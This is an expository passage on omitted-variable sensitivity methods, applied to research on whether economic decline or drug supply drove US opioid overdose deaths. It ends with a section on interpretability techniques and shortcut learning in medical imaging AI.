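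One possible defense, found in Oster's paper, is that researchers may be willing to assume the bias is fairly small and so discard the extreme solutions. Masten and Poirier accept that this can help. If the bias is at most three times the original estimate and Rmax follows the 1.3 rule, the sign of the German result holds up to a δ of 1.476. With an Rmax of 1, the same limit changes nothing, because the negative effect at 0.586 is about as large as the original estimate and so isn't extreme. Masten and Poirier recommend reporting the δ at which the sign can change, along with all the effects consistent with a range of δ values.

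Masten and Poirier also criticize a shortcut that multiplies the correction term in the simple formula by δ. Oster's paper gives it as an approximation, but they know of no formal result that justifies it when δ differs from 1. The figures of 35.9 and 2.7 in the study of language models come from this shortcut.

The method also requires the recorded controls to be uncorrelated with the omitted variables. This is implausible for counties, since poverty, smoking and disability all vary by region, as fentanyl does. According to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), such correlations can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness. Oster's paper allows for them by redefining δ in terms of the part of the omitted variables that the controls don't predict. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) confirms that her results hold under this definition, and this definition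 is why the noisy measure N worked above. But a researcher then has to judge whether δ is near 1 for a quantity that is even harder to picture.

Cinelli and Hazlett find δ hard to interpret even in the simplest case, because it mixes a variable's association with the feature and its association with the outcome. In one of their examples, δ equals 1 even though the confounder is only half as strongly related to the feature and the outcome as the recorded control is. A researcher who reads δ = 1 as "equally strong" would overestimate the confounder's strength by a factor of two.

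The best argument for Oster's method is its performance in her tests. In data on education and wages constructed to have a known true effect, her bounds contained that effect in 89 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for ordinary confidence intervals. She also compared estimates of how mothers' behavior affects children with evidence from randomized trials and meta-analyses, and only the two relationships confirmed by that evidence were robust under her method. In both tests, though, the main suspected confounder was family background, which the recorded controls partly measured, so the tests are less informative about a confounder that no control resembles.

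### Benchmarks that do not resemble the missing variable

Few people can easily judge whether a confounder could explain 14 percent of the leftover variance, so Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the confounder with a recorded variable. In the Darfur study, a confounder as strongly related to injury and attitudes as gender is would explain 1 percent of the leftover variance in injury and 12 percent of that in attitudes. It would lower the estimate to 77 percent of its original size, and one three times as strong would lower it to 32 percent. The comparison is meaningful because gender was probably the most important visible trait in the attacks.

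Many researchers use a recorded variable's observed partial R² as the benchmark for an omitted confounder, but leaving out the confounder distorts that figure too. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and an omitted confounder exactly as strong as the recorded variable, which gave an estimated effect of 0.5. Adjusting for such a confounder using the informal benchmark reduced the estimate only to 0.31, while their corrected method reduced it to the true value, 0.

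Even the corrected method fails in the example county model. Z is the only recorded variable available as a benchmark for X, and it explains none of X. A confounder as strong as Z, or even a hundred times as strong, would therefore cause no bias. Z predicts deaths very well, but it is a useless benchmark because it doesn't resemble fentanyl.

Real county features would rarely be completely unrelated, but the problem is similar. Suppose a researcher shows that an omitted variable would have to be three times as strong as poverty to explain away the association between car ownership and deaths. That seems like a high bar for another kind of hardship, but fentanyl spread from east to west along trafficking routes, and its relation to car ownership could be many times stronger or weaker than poverty's. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak benchmarks make a result look better, and ask researchers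 to show that a benchmark is among the strongest predictors of the feature or the outcome.

A noisy record of fentanyl, N, would be a better benchmark, but the researcher would still have to choose the right multiple. If the noise in N has a variance of 4, N explains 16 percent of the variance in X, and the part of U that N misses explains another 64 percent. The right multiple for X is therefore four, but the researcher can't determine that from data on X, Z, N and deaths alone.

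### From an importance score to an effect estimate

All of these methods start from an estimate of an effect and calculate how much an omitted variable could bias it. A forest's importance score measures how much the model relies on a variable, rather than an effect. The permutation importance of 6.4 for X measures that reliance correctly, so it has no bias for these methods to quantify.

Double machine learning estimates a feature's effect from the same data, using the same kind of forest. One forest predicts deaths from the other features, and a second predicts the chosen feature from them. The estimate is the slope of the deaths residuals on the feature residuals, calculated as in the negative control test but with deaths as the outcome. The analyst also splits the counties into several groups and predicts each group with forests trained only on the other groups. The method is called "double"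 because it uses two predictive models. Neither forest removes the influence of the other features perfectly, but the error in the slope depends mainly on the product of the two forests' errors, which is very small when both are small. With enough data from the example county model, the squared correlation of the residuals gives the partial R² values of 0.64 for X and 0.357 for Z.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the omitted-variable bias formula to estimates of this kind. In their basic model, the chosen feature has a linear effect, while the other features and the omitted variables can affect deaths in any way at all. The bias is then

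bias = ρ × √R²(Y) × √[R²(X) / (1 − R²(X))] × S

R²(X) and R²(Y) mean the same as before but now include nonlinear relationships. S is the standard deviation of the leftover deaths divided by that of the leftover feature. The new term, ρ, is a correlation, ranging from −1 to 1, that measures how consistently the confounder's influence on the feature matches its influence on deaths. For X in the example county model, the terms are 1, 0.667, 2 and 1.2, and their product is 1.6.

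A confounder can be strong and still cause no bias if ρ is zero. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, U is normally distributed around zero, the feature is U², and U adds to the outcome. U completely determines the feature and everything left over in the outcome, but values of U equally far above and below zero give the same feature value and shift the outcome in opposite directions, so their effects cancel out. Researchers who can't judge ρ can set it to 1 to get an upper limit on the bias.

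Predicting deaths better leaves less room for bias, but adding many similar features can leave more. The better the other features predict the chosen feature, the less independent variation it has left, and the more a confounder can distort its slope. If other measures of hardship explain 90 percent of the variation in car ownership, S is about three times as large as it would be if they explained none of it and the unexplained variation in deaths were the same.

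The theory also covers effects that aren't linear, such as the average effect of having a methadone clinic in the county. Older methods for yes-or-no treatments assume a limit on how much the confounder could change the odds of treatment in any single case. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that a limit on an average across cases is enough, a weaker and more believable assumption.

None of this recovers the missing variable. Double machine learning guards against errors in how the forests use the recorded features, and its slope of 1.6 for X is a very good estimate of the association between X and the outcome after adjusting for those features. Estimating the causal effect of X would also require adjusting for the missing variable.

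### Dividing up the recorded confounding

*ConfoundingSHAP*, from May 2026, divides the confounding bias among the recorded variables, much as ordinary SHAP values divide a prediction.

The analyst chooses a yes-or-no treatment, and the method estimates its effect after adjusting for all the recorded variables. It then repeats the estimate, adjusting for only some of them, and records how far the result is from the full estimate. A variable's score is how much adding it to the adjustment reduces this gap, averaged over all the orders in which variables could be added. This would normally require training new models for every subset of variables, so the researchers use TabPFN, a pretrained model that can make predictions on a new table without further training.

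In simulated data with 17 variables, the five real confounders received the five highest scores. Variables that predicted only the treatment or only the outcome scored close to zero, although ordinary importance scores could rank them highly. The method was also tested on data from a randomized HIV trial. Scores were close to zero with the original random assignment, and the method detected confounding when it was added to the data.

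This method is better than an importance ranking for choosing which variables to adjust for, but it treats the estimate that adjusts for every recorded variable as the truth. Suppose the treatment in the example county model is having an above-average X, and Z is the only other recorded variable. Adjusting for Z changes nothing, so Z scores 0 and the total confounding is also 0, even though the whole association between X and deaths is due to fentanyl (U). If U were recorded, the method would attribute all of the confounding to it.

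The researchers state that the causal reading requires no unmeasured confounding after adjustment for all the recorded variables. They add that a gap of zero can mean either that the adjustment is sufficient or that the biases from several missing confounders cancel out. A variable can also score zero because it increases the bias in some combinations and reduces it in others.

### Measuring the confounder's strength

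The robustness value puts the proxy ahead of the real cause because it leaves out how strongly the suspected confounder is related to each feature. Two independent measures of fentanyl would supply that information. If N and W both equal U plus unrelated noise, their covariance equals the variance of U, and the share of X that U explains is

cov(X, N)² / [var(X) × cov(N, W)] = 1 / (1.25 × 1) = 0.8

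For Z, the same calculation gives 0. A researcher can put these shares into the bias formula and assume the worst case, in which fentanyl explains all the variation in deaths that the model leaves unexplained. The largest possible bias is then √(0.8/0.2) × 1.2 = 2.4 for X, which is more than its slope of 1.6, and 0 for Z. Fentanyl could therefore account for all of the association between X and deaths but none of the association between Z and deaths.

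This method requires less of W than the correction with two proxies. Calculating the share doesn't use data on deaths, so W can affect deaths directly without distorting it. However, the method gives only a limit on the bias, not a corrected effect, and the limit covers no missing confounder other than fentanyl. The errors in N and W must still be unrelated. If both measures came from police records and their errors had a covariance of 0.5, the share for X would be 0.53 and the largest possible bias would be 1.3. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that fentanyl could not explain the whole slope.

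## Do failing county economies cause overdose deaths?

Unemployment and other measures of hardship rank near the top in many models of opioid deaths, and researchers have tested them for confounding more thoroughly than most other leading features. The economist Christopher Ruhm adjusted for a long list of county characteristics and applied Oster's method for omitted variables. Other researchers studied events, such as factory closures, that damaged some local economies but not others. The studies' results differ, partly because they examined different kinds of economic decline.

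### Despair or drug supply

In *Deaths of despair redux*, Case and Deaton (2018) use "deaths of despair" to mean deaths from suicide, alcohol-related liver disease and drug overdose. They attribute all three to a long deterioration in the lives of Americans without a college degree who became adults after 1970. Wages fell, fewer people worked or married, jobs got worse, and unions declined. On this account, opioids made an already bad situation worse.

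The rival account attributes the deaths to the drugs available. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and opioid prescriptions more than doubled by 2010. Heroin deaths then rose quickly, followed by fentanyl deaths from 2013. Ruhm (2018), in *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic*, points out that New Hampshire and Massachusetts had the highest and fourth-highest opioid death rates in 2014 despite healthy economies.

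Unemployment could lead a forest's ranking under either account, as a cause of deaths or as a proxy for the drug supply.

### Combining five measures of the economy

Ruhm calculated how much the drug death rate changed between 1999 and 2015 in each of 3,098 counties and related this to changes in five economic measures: the poverty rate, household income, home prices, unemployment and exposure to Chinese imports. He scaled each measure to a standard deviation of 1 and reversed the sign of income and home prices, so that a higher value always means a worse economy. Comparing changes removes the influence of stable differences between counties, as long as their effect on deaths is also stable, but it does not remove the influence of fentanyl, which arrived during this period.

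Putting all five measures in one model splits the association among them, much as a forest splits importance among similar features. The coefficient on income is 2.07 when income is the only measure but 0.21 alongside the other four. Ruhm therefore used a method that Darren Lubotsky and Martin Wittenberg published in 2006. It treats the measures as noisy versions of one hidden variable, the state of the local economy, and adds their coefficients back together:

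combined effect = sum of (weight × coefficient) over all measures

Each weight is the measure's covariance with deaths divided by that of a base measure, here home prices. The combined effect can be reproduced from his published coefficients:

| Measure | Coefficient alone | Weight | Coefficient alongside the others | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 2.21 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Household income (reversed) | 2.07 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
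| Home prices (reversed) | 2.29 | 1 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Unemployment | 1.37 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Import exposure | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 2.95, so a county whose economy did one standard deviation worse had about three more drug deaths per 100,000 people.

In the example county model, two proxies for fentanyl each had a coefficient of 0.89. The method would add these coefficients to get 1.78, closer to fentanyl's true effect of 2 than the 1.6 from a single proxy. But the method corrects only for noise, and it assumes that the noise in each measure is unrelated to anything else that affects deaths. If falling home prices also tracked the drug supply, the combined effect would include some of the supply's effect.

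### From 33 percent to 5 or 9 percent

Ruhm then added control variables, including age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, the foreign-born share, household type, urban or rural status, medical resources and two state drug policies. He used their values in 1999 and their changes from then to 2015.

Young people tend to leave declining counties, so a county's age mix is partly a result of its economy. Adjusting for changes in that mix could therefore remove some of the effect he wanted to measure. In a second version, he replaced each county's actual change with a predicted one, calculated by applying the percentage change in the surrounding group of states to the county's 1999 value.

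| | No controls | Controls with actual changes | Controls with predicted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined effect (standard error) | 2.95 (0.80) | 0.43 (0.49) | 0.79 (0.44) |
| "Share explained" | 33% | 5% | 9% |

Sex, race, ethnicity and the foreign-born share together account for 67 percent of the drop in the combined effect in the first version and 87 percent in the second. Adding only the foreign-born share and its change lowers the effect from 2.95 to 0.98. Adding only sex, race and ethnicity lowers it to 1.29, while adding only education leaves it at 2.98.

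Counties with more foreign-born residents may have fewer overdose deaths because immigrants themselves die of overdoses less often and tend to settle where jobs are growing. Many also live in western states, which fentanyl had barely reached by 2015. These explanations are more plausible than immigrants preventing their neighbors' overdoses. The foreign-born share can therefore reflect who lives in a county, how its economy is doing and what drugs are sold there. Racial and ethnic shares may rank so high in random forests for the same reason. Without such columns, a forest would have to get some of the same information from unemployment or poverty, and the importance of those two variables would rise.

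### How little confounding it would take

Even the smaller estimates assume that no confounder is missing. To test this assumption, Ruhm used Oster's method with a δ of 0.5, which treats the omitted variables as half as important for selection as the recorded ones. He assumed that a complete model would have an R² of 0.75, leaving room for errors in the death data. The combined effect of 0.43 becomes −0.72, and 0.79 becomes −0.14. All eight estimates in his table, which cover four groups of deaths, are negative after the adjustment, although two were negative before it. The estimate of 0.43 would fall to zero at a δ of just 0.19, and the estimate of 0.79 would fall to zero at a δ of 0.43.

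These results depend heavily on the assumed maximum R². Oster's 1.3 rule gives about 0.56 and 0.57 instead of 0.75. With the same δ, the adjusted effects are then −0.04 and 0.39, so one of the two stays positive. (The calculation also uses the shortcut for δ that Masten and Poirier criticize.)

A positive δ also assumes that the missing variables bias the estimate in the same direction as the recorded ones. Fentanyl may have biased it in the opposite direction, because in 2015 it was killing many people in New England, where Ruhm describes the economy as healthy. Leaving fentanyl out would then make economic decline look less harmful than it was. With a δ of −0.5 and his maximum R² of 0.75, the estimate rises from 0.43 to 1.58, or 17 percent by his measure. In this test, a little confounding could erase the effect, but a similar amount in the other direction could more than triple it.

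His other checks give mixed results. Economic changes from the 1990s explain almost nothing, which counts against a delayed effect. But when the study period starts in 2003 instead of 1999, the shares rise to 23 and 17 percent. For white residents alone, they are 7 and 17 percent. "Less than one-tenth" is therefore a fair description of his preferred models, but not of every reasonable model.

### What the percentages measure

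Ruhm calculates the "share explained" by dividing the combined effect by 9.06, the standard deviation of the change in death rates across counties. The result measures how closely differences in economic change between counties match differences in the growth of deaths. Ruhm interprets it as the share of the rise in deaths that the economy accounts for, but the formula includes neither the average rise, 10.37 deaths per 100,000, nor the average change in the economy. It could give 33 percent even if every county's economy had improved, in which case the economy could not have caused any of the rise.

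A better way to estimate the share is to multiply each coefficient by the average change in its measure, add the results, and divide by the average rise in deaths. Poverty rose by 1.2 standard deviations and unemployment by 1.7, but home prices improved by 0.8. Using the coefficients for the five measures together, the economy accounts for 9 percent of the rise without controls and 2 or 3 percent with them. These figures are probably somewhat low because they leave out the correction for noise. Still, the error in the formula does not seem to have hidden a large economic effect.

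Both calculations compare counties, so neither can detect harm that affected every county equally, such as life getting worse for people without degrees across the whole country. The 1999 controls may also remove some of the effect of earlier economic declines. Immigrants settled in growing counties during the 1980s and 1990s, so a county's foreign-born share in 1999 partly reflects its economic history.

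### Case and Deaton's reply

Case and Deaton replied to Ruhm's first draft, *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?* (2018), which measured despair by how much local economies had deteriorated. They object that they used "despair" as a label for three causes of death, not as a claim about the economy between 1999 and 2015. They had already tested and rejected that claim, because deaths of despair kept rising throughout the Great Recession and differences in economic distress among European countries did not match their death rates. In their view, Ruhm had repeated their finding with county data.

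They also dispute his categories. He counts suicides by drug overdose as drug deaths and leaves out unspecified cirrhosis, the largest category of liver deaths. Both choices make drugs look more important relative to the other two causes. In the later version of his study, he tests a classification that counts intentional overdoses as suicides and includes the missing liver deaths. The economic shares barely change.

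The reply rebuts the first draft's framing, but it leaves a theory that is much harder to test. A decline in marriage, religion and work that began around 1970 has no obvious county measure or exact starting date. In *Living and Dying in America*, a review of Case and Deaton's book, Ruhm (2022) questions whether the theory can explain when deaths rose and why the trend for white Americans differed so sharply from that of other groups. Case and Deaton later reported that drug deaths more than doubled between 2013 and 2019 among Black and Hispanic Americans without a bachelor's degree. Fentanyl spread in those years, so the timing fits a change in supply better than a slow decline. Lacking a degree may still help explain who was most vulnerable to fentanyl.

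### When factories close

If economic decline causes overdoses, deaths should rise after a sudden local economic shock unrelated to drugs. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compares 112 manufacturing counties near car assembly plants. In 29 of them, a plant in the local labor market closed between 2002 and 2009, while the plants near the other 83 stayed open. The two groups began with nearly equal opioid death rates, unemployment and income, and their death rates followed similar trends before the closures.

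Five years after a closure, the opioid death rate in affected counties had risen by 8.6 per 100,000 more than in the comparison counties (95 percent interval, 2.6 to 14.6). This is a large effect, since the rate in the comparison counties was then 12 per 100,000. The increase was greatest among young white men.

Venkataramani and colleagues chose not to adjust for unemployment or poverty. A plant closure raises both, so adjusting for them would remove part of its effect. The same problem affects a random forest that includes plant closures and unemployment as separate features. Unemployment could receive most of the importance even if the closures started the harm.

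The team also repeated the analysis in counties with less manufacturing, where a closure should matter less. The estimate was much smaller and not statistically significant. This serves as a rough negative control, since a new drug supply spreading through a region would probably reach both kinds of county. The main weakness is that the closures happened in only ten labor markets. If heroin or fentanyl reached a few of those early, the estimate would be too high, and adjusting for national trends would not correct it. The increase was also clearer for illegal opioids than for prescription ones, and this kind of confounding is most likely with illegal supply. The E-value is about 2.8 for the estimate but only 1.7 for the lower end of the interval.

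### Trade shocks

A change in trade policy allows a test across many more places. Before October 2000, the US government had to renew its lower tariffs on Chinese goods each year, or they would have jumped to levels set in 1930. Congress then made the lower rates permanent, which exposed some industries to far more competition than others. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, Pierce and Schott (2018) measured each county's exposure as the average gap between the two tariff rates across its industries, weighted by 1990 employment. Most of the variation in this gap comes from the 1930 tariffs, which cannot have responded to local conditions seventy years later.

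Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of county exposure raised overdose deaths by 2 to 3 per 100,000, compared with an average rate of 5 in 2000. No such difference was developing before the policy changed. Pierce and Schott adjusted for the foreign-born share in 1990, which had removed much of the effect in Ruhm's study, and the association with overdoses remained. Ruhm's combined estimate has little bearing on trade, because import exposure was barely correlated with his other four measures and got a weight of only 0.25.

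Trade exposure had no relationship with cancer deaths, which makes a general difference in health a less likely explanation. But cancer deaths cannot test for confounding by OxyContin, which was spreading in the same years. Exposure also had little relationship with suicide or liver disease. This fits poorly with the despair account, which predicts that deaths from overdose, suicide and liver disease would all rise. One would expect overdoses alone to rise if trade exposure happened to track the supply of painkillers, or if lost jobs were deadly mainly where such drugs were easy to get.

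Trade can also carry drugs directly. Moore, Olney and Hansen (2025), in *Importing the Opioid Crisis?*, find more overdose deaths in states with more imports. They attribute 14,000 to 20,000 deaths a year to this relationship and think that smugglers hide fentanyl in legal shipments. A forest trained on recent data could therefore rank imports highly as a proxy for fentanyl supply. This is less of a concern for Pierce and Schott's study, whose data end in 2013, when fentanyl was only beginning to spread.

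Research on the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) may explain why broad economic measures perform so poorly. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) finds that in an area with average exposure to Mexican competition, deaths from all causes rose by 0.68 percent over the 15 years after the agreement, and deaths of despair rose too. *The Silk Road of Ashes* also finds higher mortality in areas more exposed to NAFTA, by 2.1 percent among people aged 25 to 55.

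Finkelstein and colleagues then compared different kinds of job loss. Mortality rose by about 1.5 percent when trade lowered the share of people with jobs by one percentage point, but fell by about 0.5 percent when a recession lowered it by the same amount. The difference seems to depend on the industry, since job losses in manufacturing raised mortality and losses elsewhere lowered it. These results cover all deaths, and overdoses need not follow the same pattern. In earlier research, Ruhm and colleagues found that a one-point rise in county unemployment predicted 3.6 percent more opioid deaths. But if the effects on overdoses also differ by industry, an estimate based on overall unemployment averages a large harm from some job losses with a smaller harm, or even a benefit, from others.

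### Where OxyContin sold poorly

The supply account has its own natural experiment. When OxyContin came out, a few states required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled opioids on state-issued forms called triplicates. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2019) uses court documents to show that Purdue Pharma saw these rules as a serious obstacle. Doctors in its focus groups disliked the paperwork and did not want to give the government a reason to monitor them. The company's researchers advised it to promote the drug only in states without these rules.

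OxyContin distribution was about 50 percent lower in the triplicate states in the years after the launch. These states had higher overdose death rates than other states before 1996 but lower rates soon afterwards, and their rates grew more slowly for twenty years. Until 2010, the difference in growth came almost entirely from prescription opioids, so the later spread of fentanyl cannot explain it.

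Alpert and colleagues also had a good negative control in hydrocodone, another widely abused painkiller, which was mostly exempt from the triplicate rules. Its distribution was almost identical in the two groups of states. If despair had simply created more demand for opioids in the states without those rules, hydrocodone should have sold better there too. Doctors in triplicate states might have prescribed it instead of OxyContin, which could hide some difference in demand. But misuse of other painkillers was also similar in the two groups, which makes a large hidden difference less likely.

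The triplicate states were California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas, and all but Idaho have very large immigrant populations. The foreign-born share in Ruhm's study may therefore have been partly a proxy for low exposure to OxyContin. His only control for state prescription monitoring was whether dispensers had to report to a program, which would not capture a marketing decision from 1996.

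Ruhm finds further evidence for supply in the ages of people who died. The share of drug deaths among adults aged 20 to 39 fell by about half a percentage point a year until 2010, then rose by 0.86 points a year as heroin and fentanyl replaced prescription pills. Deaths from causes other than drugs, suicide or alcohol, his control, showed only tiny shifts between groups. It is hard to see why despair would suddenly move from older to younger adults in 2010. But this shows only that supply affects who dies, not how many people were at risk in the first place.

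Drug supply and economic decline can also multiply each other's effects. Suppose a county has 10 overdose deaths a year. Job losses double the number of people using opioids, and a new supply makes use three times as deadly, so deaths rise to 60. Without the new supply there would have been 20 deaths, and without the job losses 30. The new supply was therefore necessary for 40 of the 50 additional deaths, and the job losses for 30. These shares add up to 140 percent, so even if supply explains most of the rise, the economy could still explain a large share of it.

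### Unemployment as a cause and a proxy

County unemployment is probably both a cause and a proxy. The closure and trade studies have different weaknesses, but both find that losing factory jobs raised overdose deaths. The unemployment rate is a poor measure of that loss because it counts a laid-off car worker and a laid-off waiter the same way. It also varies with migration, ethnicity and region, which are related to the drug supply.

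This resembles the version of the example county model in which X has a real effect of 0.5. In that version, the slope of deaths on X is 2.1, and fentanyl accounts for 1.6 of it, or 76 percent. Ruhm's controls removed 73 to 85 percent of the economic association. Some of what they removed may have been a real effect, and some of what remained may be confounding, so the true split could be quite different.

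Only weak evidence supports the suggestion by Deas and colleagues that lower unemployment would save lives. In Ruhm's adjusted models, each additional percentage-point rise in a county's unemployment rate was associated with either 0.15 more or 0.18 fewer deaths per 100,000, depending on the controls, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Those models hold poverty and income fixed, so they may understate the harm. The plant closures suggest a much larger harm, but they involve the sudden loss of a major employer, which is unlike a small change in the unemployment rate. A county facing such a closure has good reason to expand addiction treatment before the layoffs begin. These studies give little reason to expect that new jobs of any kind would prevent many overdoses in a county that merely has high unemployment.

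## Reading attributions on AI models: what the model uses and what drives the outcome

Researchers can experiment directly on a neural network, while those who study how a factory closure affects a county have to wait for a factory to close. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each unit's activity is a number that a program can read or overwrite. An analyst can change a pixel, a word or a unit deep inside the network, run the model again and compare the outputs.

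An analyst can therefore test by experiment whether a model uses something. Suppose a network trained on data from the example county model, with no column for U, has learned to predict deaths as 1.6X + Z. If the analyst raises X by one and leaves the other inputs unchanged, no hidden confounder can account for the change in the prediction. This experiment doesn't make it any easier to determine the effect of X on deaths in a real county.

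Sometimes the outcome researchers want to explain is the model's own behavior, such as a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request. Everything that produces the refusal is in the program or its input, so experiments on the model can show what causes the refusal as well as what the model uses. Experiments on a model that predicts pneumonia or overdose deaths cannot show what causes them, because those causes are outside the model.

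### Scoring the inputs

The simplest input attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. For the network above, it is 1.6 for X and 1 for Z in every county. In most networks the gradient varies with the inputs, and it can be zero where the output has leveled off, even if a larger change in the input would alter the output.

Integrated gradients deal with this by comparing the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image:

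1. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input.
2. Calculate the gradient at many points along the way.
3. Average each feature's gradients and multiply by the distance that feature moved.

attribution of feature j = (actual value of j − baseline value of j) × average gradient for j along the line

When X and Z are both 1 in a county and both 0 in the baseline, the scores equal the SHAP values, 1.6 for X and 1 for Z. Like SHAP values, the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property called completeness.

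### Overwriting the internal activity

Ablation removes a component and measures how the output changes. The analyst can set the component's activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Activation patching is more targeted:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one with nearly the same wording.
2. Run the model on the false statement and save the activity of one component.
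3. Run it on the true statement, overwriting that component with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "true" toward "false."

An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features contribute to one output. Its nodes are the features active on a particular prompt, and its arrows show how much each adds to later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the broader idea of a circuit, a graph of components that together produce a behavior. Analysts often calculate the arrows from a simplified copy of the model, so they need ablation or patching to check the graph against the original.

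### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images. They scored their networks by AUC, the same measure as the C-statistic in the Allegheny County study.

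| Test images | Network trained on that hospital alone | Network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | – | 0.931 |
| Indiana | – | 0.815 |

The second network scored very well on the combined images but was hardly better than the single-hospital networks at finding pneumonia within either hospital. Most of the improvement comes from comparing patients across hospitals. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861.

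A separate network recognized the hospital in more than 99.9 percent of images from these two hospitals. This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 percent of each set overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had a rate of 9 percent and the other 1 percent, the network's score improved on the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

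An attribution that highlighted the marks of a particular hospital would therefore have described the model correctly but been a poor guide to the causes of pneumonia. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals tend to use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Severe illness affects both how the image looks and whether the patient has pneumonia, just as U affects both X and Y. Different software also labeled the two hospitals' images, so part of the gap may come from the labels. Patients also catch pneumonia on hospital wards, so the location could even be a small cause, and no experiment on the network can separate these explanations.

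DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Like several teams before them, they took COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites and negative images from the NIH, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a prediction, often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

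To test this, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the "positive" style of letter and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so altering the image could not alone explain the result. The test confirmed that the model was using the shortcut suggested by the map.

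Testing in new hospitals cannot catch every shortcut. The researchers found that networks can recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from both sources. If men had COVID-19 more often in both sources, a model could use sex as a proxy and still pass the external test. Similarly, a county model that relies on poverty can predict well in a new region.

### Hospital signals in newer models

The same problem persists in pathology foundation models, large networks trained on many tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the 50 nearest neighbors of each image in a model's internal space. If the model organized images by biology, neighbors would tend to share a cancer type rather than a medical center. Only Virchow2 met that standard. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes the same evaluation of ten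 models and reports that, for all but one, the center could be predicted from the model's internal activity with 93 to 99 percent accuracy.

A model can encode the center without using it for a diagnosis, but the classification errors in that evaluation are evidence of use. They were not random, and the researchers traced them to misleading similarities between images from the same center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a later study of 20 models, in which correcting both the stain colors and the internal activity did not eliminate the drop in performance between centers. Averages can also hide the problem. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), even models in which biology dominates for the typical image have some images for which the confounder dominates.

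Models that combine images with text use other shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested such models by removing the images from medical exam questions, reordering the answer options and substituting different images. Reordering the options lowered accuracy when the image was missing, so the models had partly relied on where the right answer usually appears. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly when the image was included. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also argues that benchmark accuracy overstates how much these models rely on the image. Tests like these change only the input, so outsiders can run them on a commercial model without seeing its internal activity.

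### Gray patches and missing effects

An intervention can mislead if it creates an input unlike anything the model normally receives. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied an attention head, a component that selects which parts of an image to draw information from. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, this head concentrated on the corner where hospitals print text. Covering the corner with flat gray increased the head's attention to the lungs almost eightfold, but it also increased attention to the corner, because the gray patch itself stood out.

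They then replaced the gray patch in the corner with realistic texture. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by about half in the images where the head had focused on the corner, and hardly changed in the others. The gray patch had caused the same kind of problem as the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example, and the solution was similar in using a replacement that could plausibly occur.

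Muhumuza and Kalenzi next deleted the head from a network trained to diagnose X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 5 percent of images, and was no more likely to change in images where the head had focused on the corner. Deleting three suspect heads changed about 10 percent of diagnoses, again with no significant difference between the two groups of images. The researchers conclude that other components also carry the text information.

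That may be right, but the results would look the same if the network did not use the text when making a diagnosis. The head already focused on corners in a model trained only on everyday photographs, so this focus did not begin as a diagnostic shortcut. The texture test measured the head's attention rather than the diagnosis. Removing the text from the image and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be more informative, because it removes the text from every pathway at once.

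A small change to the example county network shows why ablation can miss something the model uses. Suppose two hidden units each compute 0.8X, and the network predicts deaths as twice the larger of the two, plus Z. In a county with X = 1 and Z = 0, the prediction is 1.6.

| Change to the network | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Set either unit to zero | 1.6 |
| Set both units to zero | 0 |
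| Patch either unit with its value from a county where X = 2 | 3.2 |

Ablating one unit suggests that it doesn't matter, while patching it suggests that it controls the prediction. Both results are correct because either unit alone is enough to raise the prediction, so neither is necessary to maintain it.

### Every ablation has a size

Language models have a similar but messier problem. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that when they ablated an attention head, later components often made up for part of the loss. They called this self-repair and described it as imperfect and noisy. Because of it, the drop in performance after an ablation can understate the component's contribution.

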